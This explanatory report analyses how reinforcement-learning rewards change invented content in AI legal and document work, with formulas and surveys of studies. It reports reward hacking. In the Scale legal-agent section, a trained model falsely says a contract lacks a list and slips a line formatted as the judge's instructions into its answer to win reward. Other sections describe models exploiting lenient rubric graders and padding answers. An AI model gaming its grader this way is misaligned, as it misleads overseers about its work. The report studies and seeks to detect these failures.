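Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

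The simple version described earlier only subtracts the group's mean score. Also dividing by the group's standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so two attempts that score 0.80 and 0.81 get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 1.

Suppose one criterion for the acquisition memo is that it states what Harrow pays each year, which the customer list gives as $4 million. The model writes three memos that differ only in this figure. If invention is penalised, a memo with a made-up figure gets a reward of −1.

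| Memo | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the $4 million | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Invents $6 million | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −1.22 |
| Leaves the figure out | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the mean reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47, which gives (1 − 0.33) ÷ 0.47 = +1.41 for the correct memo and −0.71 for both the memo that invents the figure and the memo that omits it. Training therefore discourages invention and omission equally. With the penalty, it discourages invention more than omission.

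Now suppose that one of the three memos contains an invented figure and the other two give no figure. Without a penalty, all three rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about this criterion from the group. With the penalty, the memo with the invented figure gets an advantage of −1.41 and the other two get +0.71 each. Wei and colleagues make the same comparison with two answers, an abstention and a hallucination.

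Giving −1 to every failure, as the binary reward in Wei and colleagues' experiments does, would not fix this. The formula removes any shift or change of scale, so rewards of 1, −1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1, 0 and 0. The model can learn to prefer inventing or omitting only if the two receive different rewards.

### The condition for a fall

A simple model shows when the unpenalised reward is enough. Take one figure that the rubric might ask for, and let

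- p be the chance that the model invents it
- f be the chance that, when the model doesn't invent the figure, it finds the real one instead of leaving it out
- g be the chance that an invented figure happens to match the grader's reference answer
- w be the criterion's share of the total reward

Inventing earns w × g on average, and not inventing earns w × f. In the most basic RL method, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the push on the model's tendency to invent is then

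p(1 − p) × w × (g − f)

Invention becomes rarer when the push is negative. A figure like $4 million is hard to guess, so g is close to zero, and the push is negative as long as w and f are both above zero. For w to be above zero, the rubric has to require the figure. For f to be above zero, the files have to contain it and the model has to find it in at least some attempts.

If the files do not contain the figure, f is zero and any lucky guess makes the push positive. This is the earlier case where a guess always has a higher expected score than a blank. Guessing can also score higher when the files do contain the answer. If the model must name one of three schedules, a random choice is right a third of the time, so invention falls only if the model finds the right schedule in more than a third of the memos where it doesn't guess.

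A figure that the model hardly ever finds gives it little to learn from. If each attempt has a chance q of finding it, a group of eight contains at least one success with a probability of

1 − (1 − q)⁸

That is 94% when q is 30%, 34% when q is 5%, and 8% when q is 1%. GLM-5.1 met about 85% of LAB's criteria before training, so successes were common overall, though it may never have met some criteria.

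A real memo is also graded on dozens of criteria and gets a single advantage for all of them. A memo that invents Harrow's revenue but does well on everything else can still score above its group's average, and training then reinforces the invention along with the good work. Over many groups, this averages out if inventing is unrelated to the rest of the score, but not if, say, longer and more detailed memos both score higher and contain more inventions. With a whole rubric, invention therefore falls when memos that contain inventions score lower on average than memos that don't.

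### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Tests with short answers make this easier to check, because every answer is right, wrong or an abstention, and the three shares add up to 100%. Therefore

fall in wrong answers = rise in right answers − fall in abstentions

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to answer general-knowledge questions from memory, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Both models stopped abstaining altogether. Llama 3.1 8B had abstained on only 6.0% of the questions before training. Its right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, so its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Qwen2.5 7B had abstained on 32.5%, and its wrong answers increased.

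Gao and colleagues supplied no documents, but Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of training both with and without retrieved passages. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of questions:

| | Right, before → after | Abstained, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | 32.1% → 36.7% | 14.8% → 0% | 53.1% → 63.3% |
| With passages | 37.7% → 52.2% | 8.2% → 0.1% | 54.1% → 47.7% |

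As the condition predicts, right answers rose three times as much when the model had passages in which to find them. The difference between question sets also fits the condition. On HotpotQA, where the untrained models were right about 44% of the time with passages, wrong answers fell for both Llama and Qwen. On the harder MuSiQue, where they were right about 12% of the time, wrong answers rose for both, though only slightly for Llama.

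Even with the passages, Qwen's wrong answers rose from 46.5% to 50.1% on average. Many of the wrong answers may be misreadings of a real passage, so the table shows how the reward affects errors in general, not how often either model invented something.

### Four explanations for GLM-5.1

LAB fits the condition well, since the client's files should contain everything the model needs. According to Grupen and colleagues, the criteria check facts, citations, deadlines and dollar amounts, and the Crestview rubric has four to nine criteria for each planted issue. A fall in invention is therefore not surprising, but it has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

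| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Criteria on specific passages act as an indirect penalty | Inventions fall where a criterion asks for a passage, and much less elsewhere |
| Supported detail displaces invented detail | Memos contain more real figures and citations, and inventions also fall in parts that no criterion covers |
| Better search leaves fewer gaps to fill | Inventions fall most on tasks where the untrained model lost or never found the relevant text |
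| The criteria miss the inventions that remain | A check of every sentence against the files finds a smaller fall, or none |

The criteria may penalise invention indirectly. If a criterion asks for clause 7 of the agreement, a memo that cites "Schedule 4.2" fails it and scores lower than any memo in the group that cites the clause. This explanation is the closest to Harvey's own account, but that account isn't independent evidence if Harvey inferred the drop in invention from those same criteria.

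Supported facts can displace invented ones. A sentence about what Harrow pays has room for only one figure, so the real figure takes the place of an invented one. The effect could extend beyond the scored sentences. The model has no access to the rubric and so can't single out the facts the grader will check, which means that a general habit of looking facts up before writing them down earns more reward than care in a few places. But for the same reason, training also rewards including as many facts as possible, in case one is on the rubric, and each extra fact is another chance to invent. The gains on exact figures and the more precise excerpts from the trained model show that supported detail increased, at least where the rubric asked for it, but they don't show what happened in the rest of the memos.

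**Better search.** The companies directly measured how training changed the way GLM-5.1 reads files. In the Prism task, its tool calls fell from 104 to 42, and the text those calls returned fell from 461,000 tokens to 250,000. Since the harness summarises the transcript at about 131,000 tokens, the untrained model probably had to continue from a summary about three times and the trained model only once. Each summary can lose a figure that the memo later needs. The model also writes the summaries, so training may have taught it to keep more of what matters.

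The Prism task is a less clear example than the companies suggest. The total amount of text fell only because the model made fewer calls, as the average per call rose from about 4,400 tokens to 6,000. Some of the calls it no longer made were unrelated to search, since the untrained model had used 16 of them to create and revise the finished file. Applied Compute attributes the higher scores mostly to better use of tools and better reasoning about the documents, but that explanation covers the whole improvement, and grounding was a small part of it.

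**Missed inventions.** In the formula, a sentence that no criterion covers has w = 0, so the reward puts no direct pressure on it. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, show how far apart the scored and unscored behaviour can move. In the first stage of their training, the model saw only questions that the supplied documents could answer. It earned reward for correct answers with correct citations, lost some for wrong citations, and had no reward for refusing. They then tested a reasoning version of Qwen3 8B on ExpertQA, a set of questions from a different source that includes many the documents can't answer:

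| | Before | After the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Citation score | 42.7 | 50.8 |
| Questions answered | 82.6% | 99.4% |
| Score for refusing when it should | 43.7 | 25.9 |

Judged by the citation score alone, the model looked better grounded, but it had almost stopped refusing. GLM-5.1's criteria could have hidden a similar change, for example in how the model handles client questions that the files don't answer.

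The published evidence best supports a combination of the indirect penalty and better search. The criteria supply the w in the formula, and better search raises f, which makes invention a worse choice in every later group. A single training run changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Neither company has published a count of inventions before and after training, so it is also unknown whether the habit spread to unscored sentences or whether many inventions remain there. The safest reading is that GLM-5.1 became less likely to invent the particular things that LAB's rubrics require.

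### A reward for matching the right words

The same reasoning should apply to other models whose reward scores only the answer. One of the simplest cases is *CPTHalu*, a training method from the anonymous, undated manuscript *Continual Pre-Training for Hallucination Reduction*. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, reads a paragraph and answers a question about it, such as which country Normandy is in. The reward combines an F1 score for word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer with a bonus for getting the length right. The bonus is 1 point for an exact match, 0.5 for a difference of up to five, 0.2 for up to ten and nothing beyond that.

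The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 53% to 70% on SQuAD and from 73% to 82% on HaluEval, two standard sets of reading questions. Nearly all of the gain came from the answer reward. CPTHalu also trains the model to predict the text of the paragraphs, the "continual pre-training" of the title, but this added less than one point on either set.

This run fits the condition. The answer is always in the paragraph, the reward depends on it, and the model already got it right more than half the time on both sets. The manuscript presents the gain as a reduction in hallucination, but the experiment didn't measure hallucination. A model that answers "It is in France" when the reference is "France" fails an exact match without having invented anything. On SQuAD the word-overlap score rose by 13 points and exact matches by 17, so some of the improvement probably came from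 learning to answer in the expected form. The scores are also slightly inflated because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the validation questions. And since every question has an answer, the test can't show what the model would do when the paragraph doesn't contain one.

### Scale's legal agent

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and training for AI models, did include questions without an answer. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*, Chan, Kalmath and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models for a global law firm to answer questions about contracts. Practising lawyers had written and checked about 4,000 questions and reference answers on 30 contracts of 20 to 100 pages. The model could open a page, search for a string of text or search by meaning, and had to answer from what it found. A judge model set the reward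 by comparing the answer with the lawyers' reference. The judge did not check whether the contract supported each statement.

When the answer to a question was not in the contract, the trained model gave one anyway 21% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5. Its training had no penalty for inventing answers, but it did reward abstaining. About 5% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the model earned full reward on those by saying that the contract didn't contain the answer. GLM-5.1 is not known to have been rewarded for this.

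The answer "the contract doesn't say" became a grounded alternative that the model could find and the judge would score. The advantage formula also helps to explain how so few examples, roughly 140 in a training set of 2,750, could be enough. If one attempt in a group of eight abstains on an unanswerable question and the other seven invent something, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each invention gets −0.38, so training reinforces the rare success very strongly. By contrast, a version of the model trained to imitate GPT-5's good answers, from the same unbalanced data, did poorly on these questions.

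The gap between 21% and 49% doesn't measure the effect of RL, because the 49% is the rate of a different model, not of Qwen3 before training. The model also learned to exploit the reward for abstaining. In one case, the contract listed the documents that the lawyers asked about, but the model replied that the contract contained no such list. It then added a line, formatted as part of the judge's instructions, saying that the question was unanswerable. The judge accepted this line and gave a high reward. Chan and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to prevent this. A false statement that a contract doesn't address a point is also an invention, but a count on unanswerable questions would record it as a success.

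Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when the right answer can't be found or verified. They put back 500 faulty questions they had filtered out, some with missing data and some with wrong reference answers, and accuracy after 1,000 training steps was 5% lower. They did not report the effect on invention, but it probably increased, because a faithful reading of the contract gets no reward when the reference answer is wrong.

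### Can an answer-only reward teach a model to use long documents?

If better search explains part of GLM-5.1's improvement, a reward for finished answers has to be able to teach search. Researchers disagree about how well it can. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, argue that it mostly can't when the answer depends on several passages scattered through a long text. They treat the model as first choosing passages and then answering from them, and prove that the push towards choosing a needed passage is at most

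p(1 − p) × δ × P(the other passages that make it useful are already chosen)

where p is now the chance of choosing the passage, and δ is the most it can add to the reward. The last factor causes the trouble. Suppose a criterion asks for the client's total exposure across eight contracts, and a wrong total earns nothing. Finding the eighth contract helps only if the model has already found the other seven. If it finds each one half the time, independently of the rest, that happens in 0.8% of attempts. If it finds each one 90% of the time, it happens in 48%.

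In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model soon stopped getting better at picking out the relevant passages when the reward depended only on the answer. Training with this reward had mixed effects on RULER-QA, a test that requires combining facts from texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B gained five points and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gained two, but the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 75.2 to 73.2. When the researchers added a reward for naming the right passages, the 14B model reached 88.9. *LongR* (2026) also reports that a more detailed reward did substantially better than one for the final answer alone.

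Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoongRL*, got much better results from an answer-only reward. They hid each question in a text of about 16,000 tokens, at the end of a chain of random codes in which each code points to the next. The model had to follow the right chain to the question, then find the facts to answer it. The reward was 1 if the final answer contained the reference answer or formed part of it, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on questions that require several documents rose by 23.5 points for a 7B model and 21.1 for a 14B one. The models began to plan, look up what they needed, reason about it and check the text again when unsure, though the reward didn't score any of these steps. They could also do this in texts of 128,000 tokens, eight times as long as their training texts. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) also reports large gains on seven document question-answering tests, after training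 that moved gradually from short texts to long ones.

The choice of training questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues had a larger model try every question eight times and dropped those it always or never got right, which left 72,000 out of 277,000. They trained on easier questions before introducing the hidden ones, and later removed those that their own model solved in all eight attempts. This keeps both successes and failures in each group to compare. Chen and colleagues removed the easy questions but kept the hardest. They also rewarded the model for finding passages, and with that reward, dropping the hardest questions lowered the score on another long-document test from 38.6 to 35.8. When only the answer is rewarded, the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. The two teams also used different data and tests, so filtering may not explain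 all of the disagreement.

All of these studies measured accuracy, not invention. They still bear on GLM-5.1, because LAB's rubric is much less sparse than a reward for one final answer. In the Crestview task, separate criteria cover the facts behind each issue, so a memo that gets three contracts right scores higher than one that gets two right, even if both have the wrong total. The model can therefore be rewarded for finding one passage before it has found the others. The proof applies more strongly to criteria that combine evidence from the whole folder, such as the total exposure or the reconciliation of definitions across contracts. If this section's account is right, GLM-5.1 would have kept inventing longest on those criteria.

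## When does training without a penalty make invention more common?

Invention tends to rise when an invented detail earns the same credit as a real one, when longer answers score higher, when the grader is too lenient, or when every training task has an answer. The simple model above helps explain why. Training discourages inventing a figure only if the model's chance of finding the real one, f, is higher than the chance that an invented one earns the credit, g. Vague criteria and lenient graders raise g, and f is zero when the files don't contain the answer.

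Most of the evidence comes from small models that answered from memory or solved mathematics problems. It shows which rewards are risky, but not how often a model trained on legal files would invent something.

### When any plausible detail earns credit

An extreme case is a reward that ignores whether the answer is right. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for sounding like a lawyer:

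reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each quantity was measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. A made-up case added as much to the reward as a real one.

On 320 test questions, the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61, and the average length from 107 words to 193. Accuracy fell from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7%. The model had mostly stopped ending with the required line, "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", which appeared in 90% of answers before training and 11% afterwards.

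Sahoo and Shenk prove that never committing to an answer is an optimal strategy under this reward. The answer line earns no reward, so leaving it out doesn't lower the score, while a short answer loses the reward for length and citations. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0.

However, the model may not have learned to avoid committing. The set-up cut off every answer at 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits. Answers grew to an average of 250 tokens, so many probably ran out of room before the last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart. Either way, these answers would not be useful abstentions, because an answer that trails off doesn't show the reader that the documents lack the information.

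In an earlier abstract of this study, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Sahoo and Shenk wrote that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were structurally implausible hallucinations. The October 2026 revision does not include this claim. The figure matches 1 minus 0.107, the average score on an automatic check of citation format. That check also gives zero to answers with no citation, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model invented citations.

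All 12 case names that the check found after training passed it. This is weak evidence that the cases are real, because the check accepts any two names of at least three letters joined by "v." One name, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*, but the program that extracted the names cut some of them short. Sahoo and Shenk did not look up the names in a case database, so the number of invented cases is unknown.

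Rewarding a memo for each citation would be dangerous in document work, because an invented "Schedule 4.2" would earn as much credit as the real clause 7. GLM-5.1's rubrics usually require a particular fact or citation, which makes g much lower.

### When the rubric asks for facts the model can't look up

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics much more like LAB's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question and no source documents. Three leading models from different developers then compared the trained model's medical answers with the untrained model's. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

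The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the factual correctness scale, a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four. If the judges applied the scale literally, the average answer had about one more incorrect claim than before.

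The preference for the untrained model is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges were instructed to mark down answers that listed many items, several of them wrong. But all three judges independently found that factual correctness fell.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be gaps in the rubrics. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share the model met rose from 26% to 60%. The model can meet many of these criteria without knowing anything about the question.

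Vague criteria can't be the whole explanation, though. Criteria that required only a mention of a topic carried 3% of the weight, while those that required a specific claim carried 49%. One of these required the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The model met only 21% of the specific criteria before training and 34% afterwards.

Precise criteria are therefore not enough to prevent false claims. A small model working from memory often can't recall the required fact, so its best strategy may be to write many plausible statements, some of which might meet the criteria. GLM-5.1, by contrast, could look for the answer in the client's files. The more useful distinction is probably between criteria a model can meet by reading and criteria it can meet only by recall or guessing.

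### When longer answers score higher

In the same medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The number of factual claims rose, and so did the number of incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different points in training, and measured how closely the share of "contains something" criteria met was correlated with three counts:

| | Correlation with criteria met |
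|---|---|
| Number of claims | +0.44 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.20 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 |

This suggests that the extra errors came mostly from writing more, not from a higher error rate per claim, so a study that reported only that rate would miss them.

The simple model can include this effect. Let ℓ be the extra reward for adding one more statement, whether or not it is true, and w the weight of the criterion as before. Inventing a figure now earns w × g + ℓ on average. Not inventing it earns f × (w + ℓ), because the model gets nothing when it leaves the figure out. Invention becomes rarer only if

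f > (w × g + ℓ) ÷ (w + ℓ)

Suppose that an invented figure never matches the real one, so g is zero, and that ℓ is a quarter of w. For training to discourage invention, f must be more than 0.2, which means the model must find the real figure in more than 20% of the attempts where it doesn't invent one. For a statement in the memo that no criterion covers, w is zero and f would have to be more than 1, which is impossible, so any reward for length encourages invention there.

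Training with rubrics can also make answers shorter. In *Autorubric* (2026), RL on 402 instruction-following prompts cut the average answer from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, which a model can improve without adding facts.

### When the grader is too lenient

A lenient grader can give credit even when the criterion is precise. Mahmoud and colleagues compared training with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share that all three leading models rejected.

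With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the model seemed to be learning mostly how to satisfy GPT-4o mini. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something related but less precise. The first kind matters most for invented source items. If a criterion asks for a figure and its source, a grader that makes this mistake could pass a memo that gives the right figure but cites an invented "Schedule 4.2".

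A stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality but did not prevent it. According to GPT-5.4, one of the three judges, quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the stronger one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini, which graded GLM-5.1. It agreed with the majority of the three leading models on about 91% of medical criteria and 90% of science criteria, so it was much closer to the stronger grader than to the weak one. But most of its mistakes were lenient. On medical questions, it credited 7.7% of all criteria against the majority's verdict and wrongly rejected only 1.4%.

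That agreement is lower than the 97% that Harvey and Applied Compute measured, partly because they counted only criteria on which their two reference models agreed. The rubrics and subjects also differed. GPT-5 Mini may well be more accurate on LAB, where many criteria state an exact amount, but no published figure shows how often it is too lenient there.

Developers can look for this problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades answers every 20 steps with a stronger model from a different family, and tracks the criteria that only the training grader counts as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead plants known biases in a grader, which makes it possible to identify when a model starts to exploit those biases. Regrading can catch a misapplied criterion, but not an invention that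 can only be detected by checking the source documents.

### When every training task has an answer

A model trained only on questions that have answers gets no practice at recognising when an answer is missing. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested this by training four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell for the other three models.

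One example closely resembles inventing a finding. In a math problem, someone erases one number from a row of consecutive whole numbers, and the average of the rest is given. Shi and colleagues deleted the statement that the row starts at 1. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers, which isn't stated in the problem, and concluded that the missing number was 37.

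They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini had produced by altering solvable problems. On those, only "I don't know" earned the reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| | Trained on solvable problems | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refused unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
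| Solved school mathematics problems | 90% | 85% |
| Solved competition problems (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

As with Scale's legal agent, rewarding refusals was enough without a penalty for wrong answers. But the right proportion of unanswerable problems depends on the model. The smallest model that Shi and colleagues trained refused only 4% of unanswerable word problems when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and it needed 30% to learn to refuse reliably.

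Shi and colleagues take the 99% on factual questions as a sign that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Their experiment does not establish this, because they tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so a model that refused every factual question would have done just as well. The training data also had errors. In a sample they checked by hand, only 87% of the problems altered by o3-mini were properly unanswerable. Some of the rest were still solvable, and rewarding refusals on those may explain part of the lost accuracy.

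This study is relevant to document work because a word problem is like a very short source document, and the model must notice that the text lacks something it needs. Sim and colleagues saw a similar decline with real documents when they trained only on questions that the documents could answer. A lawyer also needs to know what is missing. Zhai, Liang and Kang argue in *Abstain-R1* that a model should explain this as well as abstain, and their reward takes the explanation into account. In the acquisition memo, the model would write that the agreement has Schedules 1 to 3 but no list of contracts that need consent.

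### Did training models to reason make invention worse?

In early 2025, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reported that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek built both on the same base model and used RL to teach R1 to reason, largely on mathematics and programming. The difference suggests that this RL made invention more common, but R1's training also included other kinds of fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate RL's effect. The gap was much smaller between OpenAI's GPT-4o (1.5%) and its reasoning model o1 (2.4%).

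Vectara found that the reasoning itself was probably not the cause. When it gave R1's reasoning to V3 and asked for a summary, V3's invention rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than without it. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered its rate to 1.5%.

People then checked 50 pairs of summaries in which Vectara's detector had flagged only one summary. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Of these, 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were what Vectara calls benign, meaning that the added detail was true or at least reasonable. For example, R1 described the television show *Weekly Idol* as South Korean, which the article didn't mention. Without the benign cases, the totals were 13 for R1 and 12 for V3. The pairs were not a random sample, but they suggest that R1's main fault was adding outside knowledge, which is still ungrounded.

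Most leading models now reason before they answer, and some, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely invent document content. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't have to make it less grounded.

Newer models do not always hallucinate less. In legal drafting, where the model has to recall its citations, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a hallucination rate of 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase after the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so a lawyer has more to check even if the rate stays the same.

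### How GLM-5.1's training compares

| Training run | Source documents | What earned reward | Tasks without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 on legal work | The client's files | Required facts, figures and citations | None reported |
| Medical and science questions | None | Mostly required facts, plus disclaimers and style | None reported |
| Yes-or-no legal questions | A short scenario | Citations, legal terms and length | None |
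| Competition mathematics | The text of the problem | The right final answer | None at first, then 10% |

The most important difference is that GLM-5.1 had the client's files, which gave it a reliable way to earn credit without guessing. Otherwise, its training had much in common with the medical run. All of LAB's published example criteria reward inclusion, so the share of its criteria that do so may be higher than 90%.

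Two of the conditions could still have increased invention in places the rubric doesn't cover. Harvey and Applied Compute do not report whether GLM-5.1's memos became longer, or how the model responds when a client asks about something the files do not contain.

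## What does a direct reward or penalty for grounding change?

A penalty for wrong answers mainly changes what a model does when it can't find a right answer. In the closest comparison, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions and retrieved passages with two rewards. When a wrong answer scored lower than an abstention, the model gave less than half as many wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Other methods reward abstention directly, or give no credit unless the source supports every claim. These methods also reduce invention, but most lose some useful content.

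### Rewards for abstaining when the answer is missing

Ground-GRPO, a method by Sim and colleagues, trains a model in two stages to answer from supplied passages. In the first stage, every question is answerable. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains an expected answer, then gains another 0.5 if its citation is right or loses 0.5 if the citation is wrong. A correct statement with a wrong citation therefore scores 0, the same as no statement. A statement that contains no expected answer also scores 0, even if the model made it up, so the model can add an invented detail to a good answer without lowering its score.

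The second stage mixes in questions that the model can't answer from the passages. The model earns up to 1 point for refusing one of these and nothing for answering it. On an answerable question, it gets an extra 0.5 for attempting an answer.

On ASQA, the refusal score of Qwen3 8B rose from 42.0 to 66.7 and its citation score from 74.7 to 88.0. Models that didn't reason before answering gained less, and some got worse. Without reasoning, Qwen3 4B's score for correct answers fell from 62.5 to 51.3, and its refusal score also fell. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1% to 4% of the questions before training and all of them afterwards. The first stage probably removed refusals so thoroughly that none of the model's eight attempts at each question included one, so the second stage had no refusals to reinforce.

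Sim and colleagues' dataset marked which questions were unanswerable. A company's archive has no such labels, so Aleph Alpha creates unanswerable questions automatically by removing the sentences that decide the answer, as in its grounding test. Parcalabescu describes the training as a game. A helper program, Merlin, gives the model, Arthur, a version of the document with the evidence, and an opposing program, Morgana, gives it a version without the evidence. Arthur should answer from Merlin's version and abstain on Morgana's, without being told which one it has. Both programs rebuild their versions during training, so Morgana always removes what Arthur currently relies on.

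In the supervised form of the method, training minimises

loss = λ₁ × (loss on the original) + λ₂ × (loss on Merlin's version) + λ₃ × (loss on Morgana's version)

and a larger λ₃ makes the model more cautious. In the RL form, the model earns reward for a right answer on the original and on Merlin's version, and for abstaining on Morgana's. The paper that Parcalabescu wrote with three co-authors also accepts a right answer on Morgana's version. The later rule, which requires abstention, suits document work better, because a right answer without the evidence probably comes from memory or luck.

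Aleph Alpha tested the RL form on the case file for a German hydrogen pipeline. Each of 100 questions asked whether the project met a legal condition, and the file didn't settle 22 of them. A 30-billion-parameter model, trained with the game on very different data, abstained on 20 of the 22. The same model trained on the same data without the game abstained on 11.

Aleph Alpha's model, trained with the game, gave 5 wrong verdicts on the 100 questions, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was the most accurate system overall, so Aleph Alpha's model must have abstained on at least 10 of the 78 questions that the file does answer. The test is small, and each system answered each question only once.

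In August 2026, Harvey reported a related result for Review Table, a product for asking the same questions about many documents. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 with a reward for precise citations, and the model's citation quality was 12.1 points higher than the strongest baseline's. The model also learned to abstain when a question did not apply to a document. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citation reward, or whether the model invented less. A model can cite better while also answering more questions that it should refuse, as happened in the first stage of Ground-GRPO.

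### Penalties for unsupported statements

Wang and colleagues apply the pressure to every claim in a long answer. They took 2,000 web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens and had a language model write a question about each. During training, GPT-OSS-120B split each answer into claims and checked them against the text. The reward was

(1 if the text supports every claim, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × formatting fault − 0.2 × thinness

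where thinness is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 1 for one with none. They tested MiMo-7B, a model from Xiaomi, on the public questions from FACTS Grounding:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with every claim supported | 35.0% | 82.3% |
| Share of claims supported | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Claims per answer | 14.2 | 6.2 |

Unsupported claims fell from about 2.1 per answer to 0.3, but supported claims also fell, from about 12 to 6. Shorter answers have fewer chances to include an unsupported claim. If every claim had the same independent chance of being unsupported, cutting an answer from 14.2 claims to 6.2 would by itself raise the share of fully supported answers from 35% to about 63%. Shortening could therefore explain more than half of the improvement.

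The reward weights help explain why the answers shrank. An answer with no errors scores 0.8 if it is bare and 1 if it is detailed, but an answer with even one unsupported claim scores at most 0. If the bare answer is certain to be supported, adding detail raises the expected reward only when the risk of introducing an error is below 20%.

The 82.3% may also be somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues count a refusal as a fully supported answer, and GPT-OSS-120B graded both the training and this test, so the model may have learned to score well with that particular grader.

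A reward can also put a separate price on each kind of error, as Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaFu*, did at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their model answers questions about what a person has clicked, viewed or read, sometimes across more than 1,000 items. It sees each item only as a few compressed vectors, but the grader sees the original text. The reward is

completeness bonus − 0.45 × fabrication − 0.24 × wrong date − 0.24 × faulty reasoning − 0.07 × missed item

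Each error counts as 1 if it occurs anywhere in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A "missed item" means the model says something is absent when the source contains it.

On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers with a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%. Completeness stayed at about 91.5%, so the model did not improve just by saying less. False statements that something was absent became 1.5 percentage points more common. This evidence is better than Wang and colleagues', because the test used a stronger model as grader than training did, and human raters found almost the same fall in fabrication (28.4 points, compared with the model grader's 29.0).

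Still, Hui and colleagues compared the model only with itself before RL, not with a model given the same RL without the penalties, so some of the drop may come from further practice at reading the compressed items. Those items are also more like a lossy summary than a folder of contracts.

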